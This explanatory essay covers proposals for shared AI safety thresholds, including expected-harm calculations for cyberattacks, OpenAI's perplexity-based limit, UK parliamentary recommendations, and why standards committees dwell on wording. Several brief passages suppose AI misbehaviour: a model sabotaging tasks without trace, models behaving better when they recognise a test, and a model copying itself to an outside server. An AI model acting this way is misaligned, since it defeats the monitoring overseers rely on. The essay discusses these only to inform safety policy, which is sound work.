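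He also changed his position on state laws, and now wants a federal law to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agreed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but doubted that anybody could write a requirement for risk assessments that a determined company couldn't game.

Amodei's principles, which he called an early outline, are not yet a bill. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI systems too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar responded to Amodei's essay on the evening it appeared, saying that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

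## Attempts at thresholds shared by all developers

AI companies promised to set their own thresholds more than two years before Amodei called for regulators to block models that pass certain thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to state when severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. Each company could decide what was intolerable, so they could all keep the promise with different limits.

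### What the companies delivered

By December 2025, twelve developers had published a safety framework, so at least four of the 16 had not. METR compared twelve published policies that year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine had capability thresholds. Nine set conditions for halting a release, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve had some mechanism for accountability. The three policies without capability thresholds may have stated a limit in another form, such as a harmful outcome.

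In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the research group SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

The evaluators also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of its peers' best practices would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median.

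| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The ceiling is highest for governance, perhaps because companies can borrow committees, audits and reporting lines from other industries. It is lowest for the part that includes thresholds. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, though they had promised something close to this in Seoul. The companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a condition readers could check.

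The absolute scores depend on a demanding standard, which SaferAI took from a paper whose first author also co-wrote the evaluation. The evaluators acknowledge that they had to make subjective judgements and that a document may not reflect what a company does in practice. A careful company with a short framework would score badly. The peer ceiling is harder to dismiss, because it counts only commitments that at least one company had already made.

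Vague frameworks may also benefit companies legally. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. It is harder to prove that a company broke a promise to pause "as appropriate" than a promise to pause at a stated test score.

### Google DeepMind's cyber threshold

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a single cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's High cyber threshold depends on what the model can do, such as automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Anthropic has no comparable cyber threshold.

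Anterola and colleagues describe DeepMind's text as outcome-based and OpenAI's as capability-based. They point out that the same model could count as High under OpenAI's framework without reaching DeepMind's threshold.

Suppose a model can automatically break into office servers that run outdated software, but criminals can already buy cheap kits that do the same. OpenAI would probably have to classify the model as High because it automatically exploits flaws that criminals actually use. DeepMind, however, could conclude that the model adds little expected harm because most of these attacks would have happened anyway.

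A model could also meet DeepMind's threshold without clearly meeting OpenAI's. It might advise ransomware gangs so well that each gang attacks twice as many hospitals, while people still carry out every step. The extra harm could well be severe enough for DeepMind's threshold. Because the model hasn't automated an attack, whether it is High would depend on how OpenAI interprets "removes existing bottlenecks".

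Two companies could therefore get the same results from the same tests and still classify the model differently. OpenAI's staff can test directly whether a model meets their threshold, while DeepMind's staff must also estimate what criminals would have done without the model.

### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues try to compare safety policies by translating them into a single unit, expected harm per year. They want developers to share a minimum standard and a way of measuring it, though any company could set stricter limits for itself. Outsiders could then audit the thresholds, and a regulator could enforce them if a government gave it the power.

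They build on two earlier works. Koessler and colleagues recommended expressing this kind of threshold in terms of expected harm. Murray and colleagues (2025) developed a six-step method for estimating the harm from a scenario such as a ransomware attack.

The basic formula has three parts:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The researchers apply it to each type of attack, once with AI and once without, and add up the differences.

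Here is an invented illustration. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into a certain kind of company, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $5 million:

1,000 × 0.02 × $5 million = $100 million

A new model raises the chance of success to 3 per cent:

1,000 × 0.03 × $5 million = $150 million

The model therefore adds $50 million of expected harm a year. If it also led criminals to make 1,200 attempts, the total would rise to $180 million and the added harm to $80 million. In their main calculations, Anterola and colleagues let AI increase the number of attempts and, for some types of attack, the chance of success, but they keep the harm per success fixed.

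They then multiply the harm from AI by an access factor, which depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if any customer can use the model through the developer's servers. It is lower if the developer restricts access, and it can be higher than 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. If the company in the illustration admits only vetted customers and the factor is 0.2, the added harm falls from $50 million to $10 million. If it publishes the weights and the factor is 1.5, the added harm rises to $75 million.

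The access factor shows how a release decision affects the estimated harm, but it is also easy to abuse. A company that wanted to release the model more widely could argue for 0.1 instead of 0.2 and halve the estimated harm without changing the model or its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues say their evidence is weakest on how much restricted access helps.

An attacker usually has to complete several stages, such as getting into a network, gaining more control and stealing data, so the researchers calculate the chance of success separately by multiplying the chances for each stage. In another invented example, an attack has five stages, and an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of completing each one after completing those before it. The chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent (0.5^5). If a model raises the chance at each stage to 60 per cent, the overall chance rises to nearly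 8 per cent (0.6^5). A modest improvement at every stage can therefore more than double the number of successful attacks, and testers might miss this effect if they looked at each skill on its own.

### Results for cyber, biology and AI research

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues conclude that a shared threshold is feasible at OpenAI's High level, since DeepMind's text describes roughly the same harm. They don't think one is currently feasible at OpenAI's Critical level, because neither DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent.

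Their calculation starts from a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who put the global damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on surveys of British businesses and American individuals, and on global cybersecurity spending. In 2024, the FBI received 859,532 complaints with reported losses of $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the global estimate. Many victims never report a crime, and the FBI's figure isn't meant to cover the world, so the researchers treat it as a lower bound.

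The choice of baseline would matter a lot if developers agreed on a relative limit. Suppose they promised not to release any model that increased annual cybercrime damage by more than 1 per cent. The limit would be $5 billion using the central estimate, with a range of $1 billion to $10 billion across the confidence interval, and $166 million using the FBI's figure.

The researchers judge what a model can do from results on a practice network, where AI agents attempt a 32-step attack. The exercise is repeatable and tests a whole attack rather than isolated skills. But success on a practice network doesn't show how often criminals would succeed against real companies, whose staff may notice an intruder and respond.

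Anterola and colleagues chose the remaining inputs themselves, including the number of attacks of each type, the chances of success and the access factors. They describe these values as illustrations, to be replaced by data from real incidents, audits and expert estimates. Their cyber figures can therefore show how the method works, but a regulator couldn't defend a limit based on them.

They use the $1 billion of damage in California's SB 53 as one benchmark for the results, although they recognise that it doesn't match their own measure. SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, whereas their baseline covers a whole year and includes spending on defence. Anthropic's draft bill also uses a number that legislators chose for another purpose.

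For biological weapons, the researchers applied the same formula but decided not to give a number, because the evidence was too weak to defend any of the values. Murray and colleagues had expected this difficulty. Cyberattacks happen every day, and insurers, police and victims record many of the results, but biological attacks with mass casualties are so rare that nobody has a comparable record of attempts, success rates and damage. The exercise was still useful because it listed the evidence that somebody would have to collect, but it leaves developers without a shared number for one of the dangers they take most seriously.

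For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring AI progress, establishing its normal rate, and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. They don't base this threshold on expected harm, because faster research doesn't cause one particular kind of damage. They believe such a threshold already covers what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI say about automated research in their frameworks.

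This was probably the most promising of the three results in July 2026, but the second step is hard, as Anthropic's repeated changes to its own baseline show. Developers could agree to set the threshold at a doubling and still disagree about what had doubled.

### The dispute over marginal risk

All these calculations depend on the baseline, and people use "marginal risk" with two different baselines. California's working group meant risk compared with older technologies, while OpenAI and Anthropic also consider the AI models that other companies have already released.

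The argument for counting competitors' models is that withholding help criminals can get elsewhere protects hardly anyone. OpenAI's clause on less careful developers rests on the same argument. Stelling and colleagues object that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time.

The earlier illustration shows how both sides can be right. Without AI, 2 per cent of attacks succeed and the expected harm is $100 million a year. Three companies then release models one after another, and criminals always use the best model available.

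| Model | Chance of success | Harm added by this release | Total harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | $50 million | $50 million |
| Second | 3% | None | $50 million |
| Third | 3.5% | $25 million | $75 million |

Suppose each company has promised not to add more than $60 million of harm. If they compare each model with those already on the market, all three can release their models, even though AI would then cause $75 million of extra harm. If they compare each model with a world without AI, the third company has to stop. It might reasonably complain that most of the $75 million comes from its competitors' models, and that holding back its own would prevent only $25 million.

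The added harm from one release is the better figure for deciding whether that release does more good than harm, but it can't show whether the total harm is acceptable. DeepMind's comparison with a world without generative AI has the advantage of a baseline that stays the same when a competitor releases something dangerous.

A company would find it hard to keep to a fixed baseline if its competitors ignored it. Anterola and colleagues quote DeepMind's view that its framework will reduce risk effectively for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. A shared minimum would ease this problem, because no company could impose a higher level of danger on the others or use a competitor's lower standard as an excuse. Somebody would still have to decide whether the limit should be $60 million or some other amount.

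### Pachocki's essay on perplexity

OpenAI suggested a shared threshold based on a much simpler measurement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the idea on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that every developer should report the same measure of progress.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. A perplexity of 2 means that it is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a model that always predicted the next token with certainty would score 1. Pachocki uses the logarithm of this number, also known as cross-entropy loss:

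log-perplexity = the average of −log(probability given to the correct token)

With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a model that always gave the correct token a 50 per cent chance would score 0.69.

OpenAI measures this on "held-out" data, which is text or code kept out of training. The table combines the scores in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column shows them as ordinary perplexity, again assuming natural logarithms.

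| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A model began to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 2.0 | Further major abilities of an unknown kind |

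Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour much better. His one example of such progress was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expected current methods of checking models to become less reliable as perplexity fell, and thought AI could bring a wave of advances in training as soon as 2027.

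A clear advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute threshold is that it would reflect improvements in training methods. If a developer trains a better predictor with the same number of chips, the perplexity falls but the compute figure stays the same. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a "natural metric to track and create limits around" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

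The measure doesn't identify a particular danger, though. Pachocki accepted that nobody could easily have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He also didn't know what would appear between 0.68 and 0.7, and thought developers might not yet be testing for it. A limit in that range would be a precaution against unknown abilities, so nobody could derive it from an estimate of harm the way Anterola and colleagues tried to for cyberattacks.

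### The proposal of 30 November

Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, turned the essay into a company position in *People must remain in control of the future*. InfoCom reports that they published it a few hours after Amodei's proposals for legislation.

Altman and Brockman proposed that developers limit how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become. Developers could raise the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improved. They would also have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. One reason Altman and Brockman gave for common rules was the disadvantage of acting alone, since OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September without knowing whether its competitors were being as careful.

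They preferred to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to demonstrate monitorability, which News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) summarises as the developer's ability to reliably monitor the model's behaviour. For instance, a model is easier to monitor if its written reasoning reveals that it is about to sabotage a task than if it can do so without leaving a trace.

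In their proposal, Altman and Brockman did not say what perplexity should mark the first threshold or how reliable the monitoring would have to be. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that made the same point about Pachocki's essay, which also didn't specify who would verify the results.

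A complete rule, with invented numbers, might bar any developer from training a model to a log-perplexity below 0.70 on an agreed set of texts until independent testers have found that its monitors catch at least 99 per cent of planted acts of sabotage. Each part would be open to dispute. A monitor that misses 1 per cent of sabotage might be good enough for a model that answers questions, but not for thousands of agents that write a company's software. Models that recognise a test could also behave better during it than in ordinary use.

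OpenAI may have left the numbers out because it wanted other developers to help choose them, which would make sense if it hoped they would agree to the measure. As of the first reports on the essay, no other developer had publicly done so. The two principles are easier to accept without numbers, but accepting them doesn't yet commit a company to stopping at any particular point.

### Can outsiders compare and check the scores?

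Developers split text into tokens differently, and this alone changes a model's perplexity per token. David Manheim (posting as Davidmanheim, 2026) noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token.

For example, two companies' models might predict a paragraph equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company splits the paragraph into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. If developers had to stop once this average fell below 0.8, only the company that uses shorter tokens would have to stop.

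OpenAI employees replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that adjusting the scores was not hard. They are right about this part of the problem, because developers could divide the total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens, which would give the two models the same score.

The choice of test data is a more serious problem. OpenAI's scores come from its internal code, which outsiders can't see, and InfoCom notes that third parties therefore can't verify them. If OpenAI published the code, other developers could train on it and get artificially low scores. Developers also train on different mixtures of data, so a company that specialised in code would do better on this test than one that specialised in medicine. An independent body could keep a varied set of texts secret and run every developer's models on it, but companies would have to give that body access to unreleased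 models.

Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledged. Besides the problem of comparing laboratories, perplexity doesn't correspond to a particular task, and it misses improvements made after the first stage of training. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some text is impossible to predict. As models approach this floor, a small fall in perplexity may mean a large gain in ability, so evenly spaced thresholds would not represent equal increases in danger.

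The most important weakness of perplexity as a safety threshold may be that it misses improvements made after pretraining, the first stage of training. Models became much more capable when developers trained them to reason step by step, but this doesn't lower their perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A rule based only on perplexity would have treated them as nearly the same. The "other evaluations" in OpenAI's proposal are therefore very important, but OpenAI hasn't said which ones it would use or what would happen if their results conflicted with the perplexity score.

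Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thought a developer could easily game the measure by making a model worse at predicting text without harming the abilities the developer cared about. Manheim agreed that deliberately sabotaging the score would be easy, but thought most other plausible measures were easier to game. Stein-Perlman also objected that a company could keep improving its methods while it waited at the limit, then advance very quickly once it was allowed to continue. He preferred limiting the computing power developers can use.

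OpenAI's publication of its scores still helps, because competitors and outsiders can now see how quickly its training is improving. As Mowshowitz suggests, developers could start by reporting changes between their own models, which are easier to interpret than comparisons between companies.

### The House of Commons report

Altman and Brockman wrote that "society must answer" how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they didn't say who would answer on society's behalf. Twelve days earlier, a committee of British MPs had proposed an answer for the UK.

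The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took its first evidence on 13 October 2026. According to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that led them to leave. The MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the companies said they would not release unsafe models, but that the hearings showed they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

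*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British protection against AI risks, starting with the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds. The committee's MPs think the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

The committee proposes that the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, supply the technical evidence, which ministers would use to decide what risk was acceptable. A new regulator, separate from the institute, would enforce the decision and could require independent checks, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit releases. The committee wants the government to introduce an AI safety and security bill in the next session of Parliament.

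This would separate the estimate from the judgement more clearly than the company frameworks do. OpenAI's leadership, for example, has the final say on both. Under the committee's plan, a tester who found that a model doubled the chance of a major cyberattack would not have to decide whether that was too much. A minister would decide, and would have to defend any release in Parliament. But ministers also want investment and growth, and may prefer a word such as "serious" to a number that voters could hold against them. To avoid this, Parliament would have to insist on a measurable limit.

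A British limit would also be only partly effective. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. A UK regulator could keep a company from offering a model in the country, but it couldn't recall a model whose weights people had already copied. The committee therefore began to collect evidence for a 2027 global convention on AI safety, to coincide with the UK's G20 presidency.

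Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree with other leaders at the G20 summit in November 2027. International Business Times' *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the compact's four safeguards: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and benefits for the public. None specifies an acceptable level of risk. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards for other countries to discuss. These could include such a level if ministers are willing to set one.

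## Why committees spend so much time on wording

In most of these cases, drafters worked hard on the wording and left the level of acceptable risk to somebody else. There are four likely reasons. Committees may prefer easy subjects to hard ones, members may talk mainly about what they all know, the comment procedure may direct their attention to single clauses, or the wording may be what matters most. Several reasons can apply to the same meeting, but we would expect each to produce arguments over different words.

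### The reactor, the bicycle shed and the coffee

*Parkinson's Law*, a 1957 book of satirical essays, describes an imaginary finance committee with 11 members. It first considers a £10 million atomic reactor. Four members, including the chairman, don't know what a reactor is, and three more don't know what it is for. Only two of the rest have any idea what one should cost. One complains about the choice of contractors. The other, Mr Brickworth, distrusts the suspiciously round figure, but to explain why, he would have to start with what a reactor is, and nobody there would admit to not knowing. So he says nothing, and the committee approves the reactor in two and a half minutes.

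The next item is a £350 bicycle shed for the clerical staff. Everyone can picture a shed, and members who contributed nothing on the reactor want to show that they are paying attention. They spend 45 minutes debating details such as whether the roof should be aluminium, asbestos or galvanised iron, and may save £50. The last item is coffee for another committee's meetings, which costs 35 shillings a month, or £21 a year. After discussing it for an hour and a quarter, they ask the secretary for more information and postpone the decision.

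Parkinson's "law of triviality" is that the time a committee spends on an item is inversely proportional to the sum involved. His own figures don't fit it. If a £350 item takes 45 minutes, the law would give the reactor in his example about a tenth of a second. He also supposes that a committee loses interest below a certain sum, which he proposes to find by research at racecourses and in Methodist chapels. The chapter is a joke with no data behind it, but it believably explains how sensible people could behave this way, because few of them can judge the hard item and all of them can contribute to the easy one.

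A real example comes from the developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system. Somebody proposed that its "sleep" command, which pauses a program for a whole number of seconds, should also accept fractions of a second. The change would have made the command match two related systems without breaking existing code, yet developers raised objections and alternatives for days, perhaps weeks. Kamp (1999), in *Why Should I Care What Color the Bikeshed Is?*, a message to his fellow developers, compared the argument to Parkinson's shed. He wrote that people assume somebody else has checked the details of a power plant, but anyone can build a shed, so everyone has a chance to leave a mark on it. Programmers now call such arguments "bikeshedding".

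Kamp was an exasperated participant describing one dispute, so his message doesn't show how common such disputes are. He also noticed that the critics were experienced developers, so Parkinson's story about embarrassed amateurs doesn't explain their behavior. Kamp admitted that he didn't know why they cared so much about a small job none of them had bothered to do.

If the law of triviality applies to AI policy, we would expect drafters to argue longest over clauses that are easy to understand and have little effect, and to approve the difficult ones quickly.

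### Discussing what everyone already knows

Mr Brickworth's colleagues never heard his doubts, which could have changed the decision. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) studied how groups lose information this way. They asked 228 students, in groups of four, to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. There were 16 facts about each candidate, and candidate A had the most in their favour. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read a misleading selection, but the four members together had all the facts. The table shows one way the facts were divided, leaving out neutral facts and the third candidate.

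| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 8 favourable, 4 unfavourable | 4 favourable, 4 unfavourable |
| What each member read | 2 favourable, 4 unfavourable | 4 favourable, 1 unfavourable |

Each member had a different pair of A's favourable facts, so the group could have assembled all eight by sharing them. The instructions warned that other members might have different information. Candidate A won in 83 per cent of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, but in only 18 per cent of the 38 groups with divided information.

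Discussion made the mistake more common. In the version shown in the table, 61 per cent of students preferred B beforehand and 75 per cent did afterwards. A did no better in groups whose members started out split between the two weaker candidates, although Stasser and Titus had hoped that such a split would lead to a more thorough discussion. After the discussion, students with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had known from the start, but not significantly more of the bad points. The researchers inferred what the groups had talked about from these memory tests and did not time the conversations.

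Part of the problem is probability. Suppose each member of a four-person committee has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows then has a 30 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7^4). People also tend to mention facts that support the choice they already prefer.

Later experiments support this. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this type. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group decision-making task* reports that groups in their analysis were eight times less likely to find the best option when members held different information than when every member had all of it. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same analysis, decision quality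 had a correlation of 0.56 with how much of its members' unique information a group pooled, and of 0.25 with how far the discussion concentrated on that information. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) This suggests that getting each fact mentioned matters more than discussing it at length.

Motivation doesn't solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, an experiment with financial incentives, most groups still chose the worse option. Sharing every fact might not solve it either. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of all groups would still fail, because people give more weight to facts that fit their existing preference. They also cite an experiment in which 40 per cent of groups found the best option when they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7 per cent when they started with preferences.

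The draft is what all members of a standards committee have in common. One member may know how often a test misses a dangerous ability, and another may know about an unpublished accident, but everyone can comment on the second sentence of clause 6. National bodies also agree on their positions before the meeting, so members start with preferences, as the less successful groups did.

The comparison has limits. In the research that Lu and colleagues reviewed, larger groups talked for longer and spent more of that time on shared information, but these groups had around eight people, while JTC 21 has 300 experts. The students had no reason to hide anything, whereas a company may want to keep a bad test result secret. The evidence also showed that one candidate was the best, but no evidence can show how much risk is acceptable. Groups may overlook less when they believe that their question has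 a provably correct answer, an idea behind the murder mystery experiment in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*. If so, a committee should be better at estimating a danger than at deciding how much of it to accept.

On this account, a committee would discuss every clause of its draft at length, whether important or trivial, while the few people with useful evidence would not share it with the rest.

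### The comment form

The commenting procedure at standards bodies also directs attention to the text. Members submit comments on a form, such as ISO's *Template for comments and secretariat observations* (2012). The commenter must identify the national body and the clause, mark the comment as general, technical or editorial, and explain it. The form also has space for the exact paragraph and for replacement text, and the secretariat replies in the last column. The US national body used this template to make a technical comment about clause 3.3.2.4 when reviewing a draft amendment to an optics standard.

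A comment on an AI risk standard might look like this. The wording is invented.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| National body | XX |
| Clause | 6.4 |
| Paragraph | First |
| Type | Technical |
| Comment | "The provider should record why the remaining risk is acceptable" is only advice. A provider could follow the standard and keep no record. |
| Proposed change | Replace "should" with "shall". |
| Secretariat's reply | Accepted with a change: "Before selling the system, the provider shall record why the remaining risk is acceptable." |

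The form suits this kind of comment because the drafters can see exactly what is wrong and what would fix it, and the commenter gets an answer. Participants in the EU code of practice did not get answers.

Commenting clause by clause works less well when a member objects that something is missing. Suppose a member thinks the standard should itself limit the risk that providers may accept. No clause deals with that, so the member has to attach the comment to a clause about something else. Replacement text is optional, but if the member writes only "this needs a limit", the drafters have to work one out. Many more members can improve a sentence than can propose a limit and defend it.

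Every comment also takes time. At five minutes each, 400 comments take more than 33 hours, so a working group that meets for two hours a week would need about 17 weeks. In its 2025 slides for the Council of the EU, JTC 21's secretariat asked national bodies to make sure comments were high-quality and reflected a national consensus, and to support newly appointed experts. These requests make sense if weak comments, or conflicting ones from the same country, were slowing the work.

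If the procedure is the main cause, committees that use such forms should argue over wording much more than company staff or legislators, who don't use them.

### When the wording is the substance

The one-word change in the invented comment determines whether a company has to keep a record. In international and European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a company can ignore every "should" and still claim to follow the standard.

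A committee could reasonably spend a day on a few words, because they can change what a rule covers or requires. After California's legislators removed "scheme, or course of conduct" from SB 53, a model that robbed 150 banks would no longer clearly have caused a single catastrophe. The third draft of the EU code had companies use their risk tiers "to inform" a decision, while the final text lets them go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable.

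Government delegates to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, also spend days on wording. They approve its summaries line by line, with the scientists who drafted them in the room, and the sessions often overrun. The IPCC links some of its words to probabilities, so that "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. Delegates who argue over "very" are therefore arguing over the strength of the evidence, and the scientists can tell them which word the evidence supports. AI drafters have no common scale for "significantly" or "severe", so they can argue over those words without anyone saying what probability or amount of harm they have in mind.

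Sometimes drafters choose a vague word on purpose. Suppose one member would accept a yearly chance of 1 in 100 that a model causes a billion-dollar cyberattack, another would accept 1 in 1,000, and a third 1 in 10,000. They can't agree on a number, but they can all support a clause that requires the risk to be "acceptable", and each can hope regulators will read it their way. They may still need several meetings to find a word that nobody objects to.

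The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls settlements of this kind "incompletely theorized agreements". In the form he discusses most, people agree on a result but not on the reasons for it. In 2025, for example, governments that wanted less regulation and experts who feared dangerous models both asked for a higher EU compute threshold. People can also agree on a principle but not on what it requires in a particular case. The AI Act, for instance, requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable", a rule legislators could adopt without settling how much risk it allows.

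Sunstein defends such agreements because they let people with deep disagreements make decisions together and learn from later cases. This works well for a phrase like "reasonable care", which courts have applied in public to many accidents, but less well for an AI threshold. The company usually applies the word first, often in private, and nobody wants to learn about the worst dangers from a long series of cases. A vague word can also make an unsettled threshold look settled. Anthropic was more candid when it wrote that its cyber threshold was "not clear at present".

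If arguments about wording are often arguments about substance, committees should argue longest over words that change what somebody must do or that hide a disagreement about where to set the threshold. These arguments should also occur in organisations that don't use comment forms.

### Counting comments and minutes

The most direct evidence would be a count of editorial and technical comments, or a record of how long a committee spends on each clause. Standards bodies already have much of the data, since commenters label each comment by type. But JTC 21 doesn't publish its minutes or working documents, so outsiders can't do the count. The risk management draft received more than 400 "reconsideration requests", which gives an idea of the workload, but the public total doesn't separate requests about punctuation from those about acceptable risk. The IPCC publishes the review comments on its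 draft reports with the scientists' replies, so researchers could at least sort those by type.

A count of comments could still give a misleading picture of how a committee spends its time. Suppose a committee receives 90 editorial comments that take a minute each and ten technical ones that take half an hour each. Editorial comments make up 90 per cent of the total but take only an hour and a half of the six and a half hours, or 23 per cent. The labels aren't fully reliable either. A member who wants "shall" instead of "should" could call the change editorial to avoid scrutiny.

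### How well the explanations fit the cases

The best natural comparison is between two drafts from the same JTC 21 working group. The group settled the familiar quality management draft first and got stuck on the harder risk management draft, the reverse of what Parkinson's law would lead us to expect. The comment form doesn't explain the difference well, because both drafts went through the same procedure. The delay fits better with the view that wording is often the substance, because more depends on the wording of a text about harm to people's rights than on that of a text about company procedures.

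The EU's compute threshold fits Parkinson's law of triviality better. Politicians argued loudly over which companies should have duties, but there is hardly any trace of debate over the number 10^25, perhaps because few of them could judge it. However, the question of which companies to regulate was not trivial. The talks were also private, so an argument over the number may have gone unrecorded.

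Parkinson's committee approves the reactor without understanding it, whereas AI drafters tend to hand the hard question to somebody else. The chairs of the EU code, for instance, asked participants whether "severity" was the right word for its tiers, then left each company to define the tiers. Embarrassment could help explain this too, since a member who can't judge a limit may be relieved to pass it on and return to a subject where they can contribute.

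Company frameworks are a good test of the procedural explanation, because a small staff writes them without a standards committee's forms. OpenAI's cyber thresholds still contain many undefined words, and Anthropic had to clarify its AI research threshold twice within five months, mainly to settle what had to double. That dispute mattered because its outcome helped determine whether the company had reached the threshold. The forms therefore can't be the main cause of vague wording or of arguments about it. They do help explain why committees are slow. Anthropic reworded two unclear passages in less than six weeks, while a committee has to answer every comment and then build a consensus.

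The experiments on shared information are the hardest to apply because outsiders can't see who told the committee what. The chairs of the EU code held separate workshops with model providers, where the providers could contribute private knowledge to the draft. But when evidence is missing from a discussion of AI thresholds, secrecy is often a simpler explanation than group habits. For example, Anthropic removed the evidence METR found most informative from the published version of METR's report.

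Overall, the cases best support the view that committees spend time on wording because it often determines what a document requires. In standards bodies, the comment procedure adds to that time. Limits are also hard to judge, which makes it tempting to leave them out. The public record is biased towards this conclusion, though, because published drafts preserve the changes that mattered and committees don't publish accounts of time spent on trivial ones.

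### Telling a trivial dispute from a substantive one

Drafters can test a dispute over wording by looking for a case that the two versions would treat differently. Somebody describes a particular model, company or incident, and the group works out what each version would require. The table applies this test to four disputes, some adapted from the earlier cases.

| Choice of words | Test case | Result |
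|---|---|---|
| "Loss of human oversight" or "loss of control", with the same definition | A model copies itself to an outside server | The duties are the same, so the dispute is trivial |
| "Should record" or "shall record" | A company keeps no record | The company breaks the rule only if it has "shall", so the dispute is substantive |
| "Completely automate" or "largely automate" | A model does nine-tenths of a hacking team's work | The model reaches the threshold only if the word is "largely", so the dispute is substantive |
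| "Severe harm" or "serious harm", with neither defined | A cyberattack closes a hospital for two days | Members can't say what either version requires, so they haven't settled the level |

In the hospital case, the members should ask one another whether such an attack ought to count as "severe". If they agree, they can put the answer into the text as an example or a number. If they don't, they disagree about how much harm to accept, and choosing a different adjective won't resolve that.

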